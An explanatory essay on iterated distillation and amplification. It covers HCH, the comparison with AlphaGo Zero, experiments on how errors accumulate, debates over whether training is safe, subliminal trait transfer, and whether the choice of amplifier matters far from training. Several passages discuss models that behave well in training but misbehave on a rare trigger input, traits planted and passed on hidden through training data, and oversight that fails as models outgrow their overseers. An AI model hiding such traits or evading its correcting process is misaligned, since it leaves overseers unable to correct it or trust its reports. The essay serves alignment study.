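Christiano described the ideal result in *Humans Consulting HCH*. HCH, a recursive acronym of the title, is a human who can consult a machine that answers exactly as that human would with access to the same machine, so the consultations never end. According to a comment posted under Christiano's username on a copy of the post, each further level requires another training process, so a real system can only approximate this ideal. Even a finite version is large. If everyone consults two others, ten levels of consultation involve 2,047 people, and X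 has to reproduce their joint answer by itself.

Christiano called HCH the best precise model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also a problematic one. For example, if the human would make the same mistake at every level, that mistake is part of HCH, so a trained model could match HCH perfectly and still be wrong.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

| | AlphaGo Zero | IDA |
|---|---|---|
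| What the model does | Suggests moves and evaluates positions | Answers questions |
| Amplifier | MCTS, a fixed algorithm | A human directing copies of the model |
| Training target | Visit shares and the result of the game | The combined answer |
| Outside signal | The rules determine who won | None |

Christiano didn't want to use tree search as the amplifier outside games. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he wrote that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A commenter, Ofer, explained that a search maximises whatever goal it is given, and a strong enough search will exploit any flaw in that goal. Christiano hoped that letting an aligned model "think longer" would make it more capable without this problem.

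The lack of an outside signal is a disadvantage. When the commenter Charlie Steiner pointed this out, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than IDA in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

Christiano described AlphaGo Zero's amplifier as MCTS plus a rollout to see who wins, but AlphaGo Zero's search uses no rollouts. Information about who actually wins enters mostly during training, through the results of self-play games. Distillation in AlphaGo Zero therefore combines imitation with a check against real outcomes. In IDA, the training step has only the amplified system's answers to learn from, so it is less protected against errors than the analogy with AlphaGo Zero suggests.

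### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested whether the loop could work at all without an outside objective. They used five artificial tasks:

- applying a permutation (a rule that rearranges up to 64 items) as many as 63 times
- finding the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables
- adding up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern
- finding the shortest distance between two points in a network
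- finding the label that belongs to a point's part of a network

A short program took the place of the human. For example, to apply a permutation 12 times to an item, the program queries X for the item reached after 6 applications, then queries X again for the item reached from there after another 6. The program can look up a single application directly, and the result is always correct.

Training began with problems of size 8 and moved up to size 64 as X improved. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, though each question took about twice as much computing. Christiano and colleagues consulted the program that stood in for the human only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples. This is an encouraging sign that the method would need little human time, although real questions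 are much harder to break down.

X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. Errors also accumulate, because the answer to a hard question depends on several answers to easier ones. Suppose training adds a 0.1% chance of error each time the number of applications doubles. Each answer uses two answers from the level below, so the error rates over five levels are about 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.1%. (These figures are invented and assume that errors are independent.)

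The experiments did not test safety in unfamiliar situations. The test problems were new but had the same range of sizes as the training problems. The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often, which the developer would have to ensure in a realistic application. If H asked a subquestion unlike anything in training, X would already be off-distribution during amplification, and any mistake it made could enter the next training answer.

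The experiments also could not show whether X would keep a human's aims, because the program that stood in for the human had no aims, only a correct way of splitting each problem. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei said they had done only preliminary work on their methods and that later versions would probably include feedback from actual humans.

### Later experiments

In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, Richard Möhn used a tiny version of the 2018 system to study what happens when the overseer (here, the amplified system) makes mistakes. Möhn reports that the trained model became more reliable than its overseer, but that the experiments gave few other insights.

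X can outdo the overseer when the overseer's mistakes are random. If the overseer gets a question wrong one time in ten, most of the answers X is trained on are right, and its most probable answer will be right. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a language model on filtered answers. But if the overseer always gives the same wrong answer to one kind of question, distillation can pass that error on, because X has no right answers to that kind of question to learn from.

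The AI company Deep Cogito has applied the name IDA to much larger models. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) presents four language models with 70 to 671 billion parameters. Each model's own long reasoning serves as the amplifier, and training aims to make the model anticipate the result of that reasoning. According to the company, the largest model roughly matched the latest version of DeepSeek R1, a leading open reasoning model at the time, with reasoning chains 60% shorter. Training all eight of the company's models, including earlier ones, cost less than $3.5 million.

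Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* called IDA a promising alignment technique, but the results for the second version are about capability. The method also has no human directing the amplification, which is the part Christiano relied on to pass on human values. It is closer to AlphaGo Zero's loop, with a less reliable search.

### Can the next amplification repair the damage?

Christiano's proposal may not need a perfect training step. AlexMennen (2018) argued this in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* by separating two ways a Go program can fail. It can try to win but play weakly, in which case it is aligned but not very capable. It can also be very good at steering games towards positions it rates highly, whether or not they lead to a win, which makes it capable but misaligned. Combining MCTS with a value network that gives arbitrary ratings could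 produce this second kind of program.

AlphaGo Zero can behave a little like this when its value network overrates a bad position, because the search then steers towards it. But the search also looks at what follows from the position, which tends to reveal the mistake. Amplification therefore improves both capability and alignment. The training step only approximates the search's result, so AlexMennen expected it to make both worse. Since AlphaGo Zero still improved over many rounds, the gains must have exceeded the losses.

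AlexMennen concluded that IDA should aim for the same balance. Distillation may unavoidably do some harm to alignment, but it has to be harm that the next amplification corrects.

A simple model shows what this requires. Let E be the share of questions on which the trained model goes wrong. Each amplification repairs a fraction r of these errors, and each distillation adds new errors on a share a of questions. Then

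E(next) = (1 − r) × E + a

and E settles at a/r. With r = 80% and a = 2%, an initial error rate of 10% falls to 4%, then 2.8%, and settles at 2.5%. If amplification repairs only 10% of the errors, E settles at 20%, so the process makes this model worse. It isn't enough for amplification to repair some of the damage. It has to repair it quickly compared with the rate at which training adds more.

If one wrong subanswer spoils the whole answer, an amplifier that uses m subanswers multiplies a small error rate by about m before it repairs anything. Errors stay under control only if m × (1 − r) is less than 1, where r is the fraction of the resulting errors that the amplifier catches. With ten subanswers, it would have to catch more than 90% of them. To offset this, Christiano proposed having several copies of the model discuss and vote on each decision. If three copies each have an independent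 5% chance of error, a majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same systematic mistakes, which voting doesn't fix.

### Errors that the amplifier can't see

In the shortest-distance task, the amplifier catches some errors and misses others. To find the distance from x to y, the program queries X for the first point on the route. If that point isn't connected to x, the program returns a question mark instead of a number. But it doesn't detect the error when X returns a connected point that leads to a detour, so the distance it returns is too long.

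A later round may still repair this mistake, because another part of the program compares two possible first steps and keeps the one that X estimates to be closer to the destination. But this works only if X, the same model that made the mistake, ranks the two steps correctly.

In the simple model, suppose that 0.1 of the 2 percentage points added in each round are errors that amplification never repairs. The table gives the resulting error rates, starting from 10% visible errors and no hidden ones:

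| Round | Visible errors | Hidden errors, if only copied | Hidden errors, if each answer needs two subanswers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 1.0% | 64% |

The visible errors level off after a few rounds, while the hidden ones keep growing. Someone who measured only the errors the amplifier can detect would conclude that training was stable. The last column is pessimistic because it assumes that every hidden error in a subanswer spoils the answer and that nothing else corrects it, whereas real questions often have some redundancy.

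*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when training repeats without an amplifier. The researchers gave language models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a tendency to give harmful advice, then trained each generation on text from the one before. In ordinary fine-tuning, each generation started from the original model, so the trait could pass on only through the text. With enough examples, a mystical and effusive style lasted for at least 20 generations without growing stronger.

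Traits rarely grew, and whether they did depended on small details. In one set-up, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it nearly vanished by the sixth generation. In another series, which used free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Traits did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues kept updating the same model to prefer its latest answers to the original model's. This growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original model.

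These results fit the third column of the table better than the last, and some hidden errors might even fade. But none of the models combined several answers from copies of itself into one answer, the step that makes errors multiply in the last column. Christiano's X also learns continually, but from amplified answers rather than from a preference for its own answers. A more direct test would be to plant a trait in X, hide it from H and then run IDA.

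KataGo's misjudgement of rings is a real example of an error the amplifier doesn't reliably repair. In Go, an outside opponent can at least expose such an error by winning. IDA has no equivalent test for a slightly wrong value judgement, especially if H finds the resulting answers convincing.

The repair rate may also fall as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates that oversight through a chain of increasingly strong systems succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. To avoid a large gap, IDA uses the latest copies of the model to help H. This should keep the overseer ahead of the model it trains, but only if the copies are honest about what they find.

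### The dispute over a safe training step

Ofer's main objection in the *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thread was that an arbitrary supervised learning step is not safe. Like a policy network that matches its search in every training position, X could match H in every familiar case but pursue something else in an unfamiliar one. Ofer considered this the hardest problem for IDA. Unlike the errors in the simple model, a single failure of this kind could do irreversible damage before the next amplification could repair it.

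Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied by pointing to techniques for worst-case performance that Christiano had discussed. Christiano had three in mind.

Adversarial training uses an attacker to search for inputs that would make the model behave catastrophically, then trains the model on them. The amplified system could judge which outputs are catastrophic, since it should be smarter than the model under test. But the attacker has to find every serious kind of failure, and Christiano recognised that the real world will probably produce some that no training procedure finds.

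Verification tries to prove that no input causes unacceptable behaviour. This requires a precise definition of "unacceptable", and nobody can write one that covers everything H cares about. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the standard, and proving that the fast model never violates it. The fast model would then be as reliable as the slow one, but the proof could require enormous resources.

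Transparency means examining the model's internal computation. Christiano argued that competent harmful behaviour, as opposed to a clumsy error, has to draw on abilities the model acquired in training. The parts of the model that produce it should therefore be active on training inputs, where researchers can study them without knowing which unusual input would trigger the harm. Sandmann and colleagues' correction to a chess network gives this some support, because they derived it from ordinary games. However, they already had thousands of examples of the failure they were trying to explain.

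Ofer accepted that these methods could help create aligned systems, but thought that IDA would then fall behind systems developed without such restrictions. A developer who can use any network and any training method has more options than one limited to those that people can trust. Wei Dai similarly thought that optimising for efficiency alone will probably produce more efficiency than optimising for both efficiency and safety.

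To make the objection concrete, Ofer imagined that OpenAI could build an artificial general intelligence in a certain time without regard to safety, and estimated how much longer an aligned version would take with IDA:

| Time needed, relative to the unrestricted project | Ofer's probability that IDA needs no more than this |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3% |
| 2 times | 5% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 60% |

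These are personal guesses about a narrow version of IDA, in which distillation is only supervised learning plus whatever makes it safe. Ofer still thought amplification might be the most promising approach, but would probably need help from governance, such as limits on who can buy very large amounts of computing power.

Christiano was more optimistic. In 2017 he gave the basic strategy a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually training harmless, state-of-the-art agents. He later wrote that the three techniques all seemed very difficult, but that he knew of no convincing reason they must fail. Wei Dai doubted that early research would settle the matter, because little progress could mean that the problem is impossible, that the approach is wrong, or that the researchers started too early.

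Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a more general objection in a critique that MIRI published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. He said he could see no single set of assumptions under which the whole scheme works. He argued that a model trained to imitate a person mostly behaves like the person but has strange irregularities, and he doubted that many such models could form a large system that still does what people want.

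A possible answer is that X need not match H in every detail. X can make ordinary mistakes as long as it never chooses actions well designed to disable the process that corrects it. Many different models might meet this simpler requirement. The disagreement is then about whether training can secure even one simple property in every situation, including those that neither H nor an attacker has thought of.

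Later work on adversarial training has addressed parts of this problem. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post based on research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, considers a model that performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input in use. The attacker may be unable to produce that input. For example, the model might misbehave only after reading a genuine newspaper from ten years in the future, which no one can write today. The relaxed method lets the attacker describe such a situation instead, then estimates how likely the model is to misbehave in it. This estimate requires some understanding of the model's internal workings, so the method also depends on transparency.

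*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the ordinary method on a filter meant to block stories in which someone gets hurt. People searched for failures, some with a software tool, and the researchers trained the filter on what they found. The time needed to find a new failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but people could still fool the filter in under an hour. Tseng and colleagues got similar results with their defences in Go.

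## Whether the choice of amplifying decision procedure matters far from training

The commenter who answered Vendrov in 2022 suggested that the choice of amplifying decision procedure, such as minimax or averaging, could matter far from training. In the commenter's scenario, two networks are trained on the decisions of different procedures that agree in the situations training covers. The networks also agree in those situations, but far from them they may behave differently, and one may do much worse than the other. The commenter gave neither a mechanism nor an example.

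### Minimax and averaging

Suppose move A allows the opponent two replies, each leaving the player with 0.6, while move B allows two replies that leave 0.9 and 0.1. Minimax, which goes by the opponent's best reply, and averaging both choose A. If B allows one more reply worth 0.9, averaging switches to B and minimax still chooses A:

| Move | Replies | Minimax value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
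| A | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B, familiar position | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B, unfamiliar position | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

A program that still searches when it plays applies its rule in every position, so the minimax version and the averaging version certainly choose differently in the unfamiliar one. For such programs the suggestion is plainly true. Which choice is better depends on the opponent. B is a mistake against someone who finds the reply worth 0.1, and a good move against someone who picks replies at random. (The contrast is sharpest for short searches, since a long MCTS comes closer to minimax.)

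A distilled network doesn't contain the teacher's rule. If it trained only on familiar positions, it learned that A was the right move there. It might have learned to avoid any move that allows a reply worth 0.1, to prefer the higher average, or just to play A on similar-looking boards. All three fit the training data equally well but can lead to different moves in the unfamiliar position. It is much less clear that the teacher's rule affects which one the network learns.

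### Causal and evidential decision theory

The commenter was thinking of decision theories, and the two best known are causal and evidential decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines both through expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × U(a, s)

Here a is an act, s is a possible state of the world, and U(a, s) is how good the act's outcome would be in that state. The theories differ in what "P(s if a)" means. In evidential decision theory, it is the ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely s is given the news that the agent does a. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about, so if the act can't influence s, s has the same probability whatever the agent does.

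In ordinary problems the two theories agree. Suppose a student assigns a utility of 100 to passing an exam and −10 to studying, and studying raises the chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Under both theories, studying has an expected utility of 70 and not studying has 40, because the link between studying and passing is entirely causal.

They recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

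| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, evidential decision theory values the single box at $900,000 and both boxes at $101,000, so it recommends one box. Causal decision theory treats the contents as fixed, because the choice can't change them now, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the chance that the million is there. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer, and causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational choices.

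*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the whole class of such problems, which arise when an action gives evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. Another example is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin, where cooperating is good evidence that the twin will cooperate but doesn't cause the twin to do so. Such situations may be rare for people, but software often exists in many copies, and a program that deals with its own copy faces the twin problem directly.

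That observation comes from *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019), the closest theoretical work to the commenter's suggestion. Oesterheld considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer. The overseer uses one decision theory to compute the score, and the agent may use another to choose its act. The overseer's theory determines the agent's behaviour if the overseer judges only the act, but the agent's own theory determines it if the overseer sees the outcome.

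In Newcomb's problem, for example, an evidential overseer who sees only the act gives a score of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The agent's act causes its score, so even a causal agent takes one box. A causal overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance the million is there gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, so the agent takes both. But if the overseer sees how much money the agent received, both kinds of overseer give the same score. The agent must then work out which act leads to more money, and its answer depends on its own decision theory.

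Distillation resembles judging the act, because the training target comes from the amplifier's evaluation and not from what happened afterwards. The network should therefore inherit the amplifier's decision theory in the situations the amplifier labels. Oesterheld's analysis leaves out the learning process and assumes the agent already has a model of its situation, so it doesn't cover what a network trained only on exams would do with Newcomb's problem.

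### Identical data produce identical networks

The main objection to the suggestion is that two procedures that give the same answer in every training situation produce the same training data. The result of a training run depends on that data, the network's starting parameters, and random choices such as the order of the examples. If the starting parameters and random choices are also the same, one round of imitation yields identical networks, which agree in every situation, however unfamiliar.

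A network may also learn nothing about the feature that separates the procedures. Suppose one of its inputs is 1 when a predictor is present and 0 otherwise. If that input is 0 throughout training, the training data don't affect the weights attached to it. Those weights stay at their starting values, or shrink if the loss penalises large parameters. When a predictor appears, the network's response depends partly on those arbitrary weights.

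A commenter in *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* argued that gradient descent favours behaviours with short descriptions. If so, the network generalises from its training in some simple way, whichever procedure supplied the answers. The commenter also thought that most short programs for a given behaviour are not coherent decision-makers. A distilled network might then follow neither decision theory, and its answers to Newcomb's problem might vary with the wording.

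The suggestion therefore holds only if the procedures produce some difference in the data or in the network's starting point. The data includes more than the choice of best move, so it could differ in other ways.

### Graded targets and different games

The formula that Grill and colleagues derived for AlphaZero's visit shares shows what they add to the chosen move alone. With equal priors for A and B and a regulariser weight of 0.1, the familiar position above gives these targets:

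| Procedure | Target for A | Target for B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 71% | 29% |
| Minimax | 91% | 9% |

Both procedures choose A, but the targets differ because minimax gives B a much lower score. Over many positions, a network could learn from these targets how heavily its teacher weighs a single bad reply, and apply that weighting in other positions.

The two decision theories can't introduce a difference in the same way. In the exam problem they agree on the expected utilities, 70 and 40, as well as on the better choice, so any grades computed from these utilities would also be identical. The grades could differ only if the training problems contained correlations that aren't causal, and then they would no longer be ordinary problems.

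Graded decisions also change which positions a program trains on. AlphaZero explores in the opening by sampling moves from these targets, so the averaging program would play B in 29% of the games that reach this position, and the minimax program in 9%. The averaging network would train on about three times as many positions after B, including some with the strong reply. It might learn to handle that reply better, even though its teacher gives the reply less weight. That difference would come from the extra positions and not from the rule itself, so an experiment on the rule has to give both networks the same positions.

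### Differences left over from earlier rounds

Two procedures can also disagree early in training and agree later. Suppose an early value network rates the replies to B at 0.9 and 0.5. Averaging gives B 0.70 and chooses it over A, while minimax gives B 0.50 and chooses A. Once the value network's rating of the second reply is corrected to 0.1, both procedures choose A. The two networks now train on the same data, but their parameters differ because their earlier training data did.

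*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) helps to answer whether such a difference can survive. The researchers built language models that contain several ready-made policies, then trained them further to see which policy would prevail. Each response names the policy it follows, so the researchers could count how often each policy was used.

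In the experiment closest to the commenter's suggestion, every question carried a year from 2024 to 2027. Three policies answered correctly up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused questions from later years. The researchers mixed them in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%, then used reinforcement learning on 2025 questions only. The 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward on these questions because both answer them correctly, and they differ only on questions from 2026. After training, the model followed the 2025 policy, which had started with more weight than the 2026 policy, 81% of the time.

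Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which training changes only the policies' weights. Let w be a policy's weight, r its average reward and R the average reward of the whole mixture. Training raises the policy's score, from which the program calculates its weight, at the rate

w × (r − R)

If two policies earn the same reward, the one with more probability gains faster, and the ratio between them grows. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a refusal earns 0, and the 2024, 2025 and 2026 policies start at 80%, 15% and 5%. By the time the 2024 policy has fallen to 5%, the 2025 policy has risen to about 90%, while the 2026 policy is still at about 5%. The ratio of the 2025 policy to the 2026 policy has grown from 3 to about 17. Imitation with a logarithmic loss can widen a lead in a similar way.

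An early advantage can therefore determine behaviour in unfamiliar situations, even when later training rewards both policies equally. The effect can be extreme. In a simpler experiment, one policy answered questions labelled A and refused the same questions when they were labelled B, while another did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B from 40% to zero.

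But the researchers put these policies into the model by hand, and they describe their experiments as small and synthetic. A few early rounds with minimax might not give a chess network anything as distinct as a "minimax policy". The experiments show that an early difference can persist and grow, but they don't show that the choice of amplifier creates one.

### Traits hidden in the data

Training data can also pass on a model's traits when the data looks unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy often developed the same preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

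Their explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters. Let the teacher's parameters differ from that starting point by a small Δ, and let J describe how the outputs for a given input change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so on any input, even a list of numbers, the student either moves towards the teacher or stays put. The proof covers only one step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the study to many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

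Researchers disagree about whether the shared starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student needs the same internal structure to trace the odd patterns in the numbers back to the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) says that the effect occurs primarily between models with the same initialisation. The best evidence against a strict requirement comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small language models whose starting parameters and order of training data they could vary separately, and counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every untreated control:

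| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer without a shared starting point was weak but too frequent to be chance. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, transfer was more consistent, and sharing a starting point gave no consistent advantage. This is partly because these probabilities can include words for the preferred animal even when the text doesn't. Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison in a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, and transfer dropped sharply but did not disappear when teacher and student came from the same model. This is further reason to expect a student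 to pick up more from graded targets than from single answers.

Subliminal learning doesn't overcome the objection from identical data, because the owl-loving teacher writes different numbers from an ordinary one. It also has little bearing on a chess program whose two search rules use the same network. The rules are in the surrounding program, not in the network's parameters, so the shared-start argument doesn't apply.

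The comparison is closer for language models. A developer could instruct a model to decide by evidential decision theory, collect its answers to ordinary problems and train a fresh copy on them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a preference for an animal in the same way, through an instruction that the student never saw. The two theories would recommend the same acts in ordinary problems, but the answers might differ slightly in wording or length, and a student might pick up the theory from those differences. Studies of subliminal learning have mostly looked at simple preferences for animals, trees or colours, and a way of making decisions may not transfer as easily.

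Subliminal learning fits the commenter's suggestion well in one respect, because the student trains on numbers but its new preference appears in a conversation about a very different subject, animals. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with the model's default system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of every conversation) in place. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers with the same prompt, but in only about 13% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

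Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with all parameters trained, in a much smaller model, so training all parameters doesn't always prevent transfer.

A trait that disappears from behaviour may still be present in the network. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations, each a fresh copy of the same model trained on numbers its predecessor generated. The models mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers after one generation and 21.1% after ten, a relative fall of about a tenth per generation. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every test question.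 When the researchers added a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model, it mentioned owls even without the prompt.

Vo and colleagues chose two of the teachers because those two produced usable numbers, so these three chains don't give a typical rate. In IDA, the amplifier would also reapply its decision procedure every round, so a trait that came from the procedure would not have to persist on its own.

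### A search designed for a wrong simulator

Search researchers have changed the decision procedure specifically to cope with unfamiliar conditions. An ordinary MCTS assumes that its simulator matches the real world. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, replaced the usual estimate of an action's value with a pessimistic one:

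Q = worst-case reward + γ × worst-case expected value of the next state

The worst case covers every set of probabilities within a chosen distance of the simulator's, and γ discounts later rewards. The search combines the values of the available actions with a power mean, which raises each value to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. For two equally visited actions worth 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.50 at p = 1, the plain average, and 0.64 at p = 2. As p grows further, the result approaches 0.9, the better of the two values.

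One test was Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid with hazards and its moves sometimes fail. The planner assumed that 30% of moves would fail, and the researchers then varied the true rate. The two robust versions below differ in how they measure the distance between probabilities:

| True failure rate | Standard search | Robust, chi-squared distance | Robust, Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
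| 10% | 15% | 55% | 58% |
| 30% (as planned) | 10% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 7% | 18% | 20% |

The procedure clearly matters here, but it also matters in familiar conditions, since the robust versions succeed about three times as often even when the simulator is right. The choice of distance matters too. A third robust version, based on total variation, reached only 12% at the planned rate.

In another test, a gambler tries to reach a target sum through a series of bets. When the planner assumed a winning chance of 50% or more, the standard search placed one large bet, which failed badly if the true chance was lower. The robust versions made smaller bets in sequence. Someone watching both programs in familiar conditions could have noticed this caution before the odds changed.

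All of these programs keep their search when they act, and in that case the suggestion is plainly true. Dam and colleagues didn't test the suggestion directly, because they didn't train a network on the robust planner's decisions and then remove the planner. Barzdukas and colleagues did train networks, but they didn't test it directly either, because their policies didn't come from different amplifiers.

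### An experiment that would test it

A direct test could use a small board game and one fixed evaluation function, so that minimax and averaging work from the same numbers. The researchers would train only on positions where both rules choose the same move, and keep the positions where they disagree for the test. They could then let in one possible source of difference at a time:

| Training | What differs between the two networks |
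|---|---|
| Chosen moves, same positions | Nothing, so any difference reveals a fault in the set-up |
| Move probabilities, same positions | The graded targets |
| Chosen moves, after early rounds in which the rules disagreed | The starting point |
| Move probabilities, each program's own games | The targets and the positions |

The experiment would measure how often each network plays the move minimax would choose in the test positions. If networks taught by minimax do so 70% of the time and networks taught by averaging 40%, the choice of rule affects how they play there. A difference between 56% and 54% would mean little if repeated runs with the same teacher differ by five points. A second set of unfamiliar positions, where the two rules agree, would show whether one network is simply weaker.

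To compare decision theories, the researchers would train networks on ordinary problems and test them on Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is a useful control, because both theories recommend taking both boxes once the agent sees the million. Language models have probably read about Newcomb's problem, so the researchers would have to measure the models' leanings before training or use small networks trained from scratch. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, already studies how learning algorithms behave in such problems and could supply the test environments.

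The researchers would also have to decide whether the amplifier evaluates single acts or whole policies. A causal decision theorist who faces the boxes takes both. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal decision theory can recommend cultivating a disposition to take one box, if the agent does so before the prediction. Choosing a network's training targets is much like cultivating a disposition. A causal amplifier that labels single acts would teach the network to take both boxes, while one that chooses the network's whole policy in advance would teach it to take one, as an evidential amplifier would. The networks trained under the two theories might then differ less than the acts the theories recommend.

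The commenter expected every model to fail far enough from training, so the test positions should become unfamiliar gradually. Where both networks fail, they may differ only in what kind of nonsense they produce. The choice of procedure could matter most before that point, in situations that are new but where the network's behaviour still makes sense. The commenter thought that a better concept than robustness might start from how behaviour in familiar situations extends to new ones.

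The commenter also wanted new models to be ready before anyone goes that far, but updating a model on the latest situations may not prepare it for later ones. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained their model on 2026 questions after the 2025 ones, it switched to the 2026 policy 96% of the time, but its accuracy on 2027 questions was zero at every stage. None of the policies in the mixture answered 2027 questions, so training on earlier years could not select one that did.
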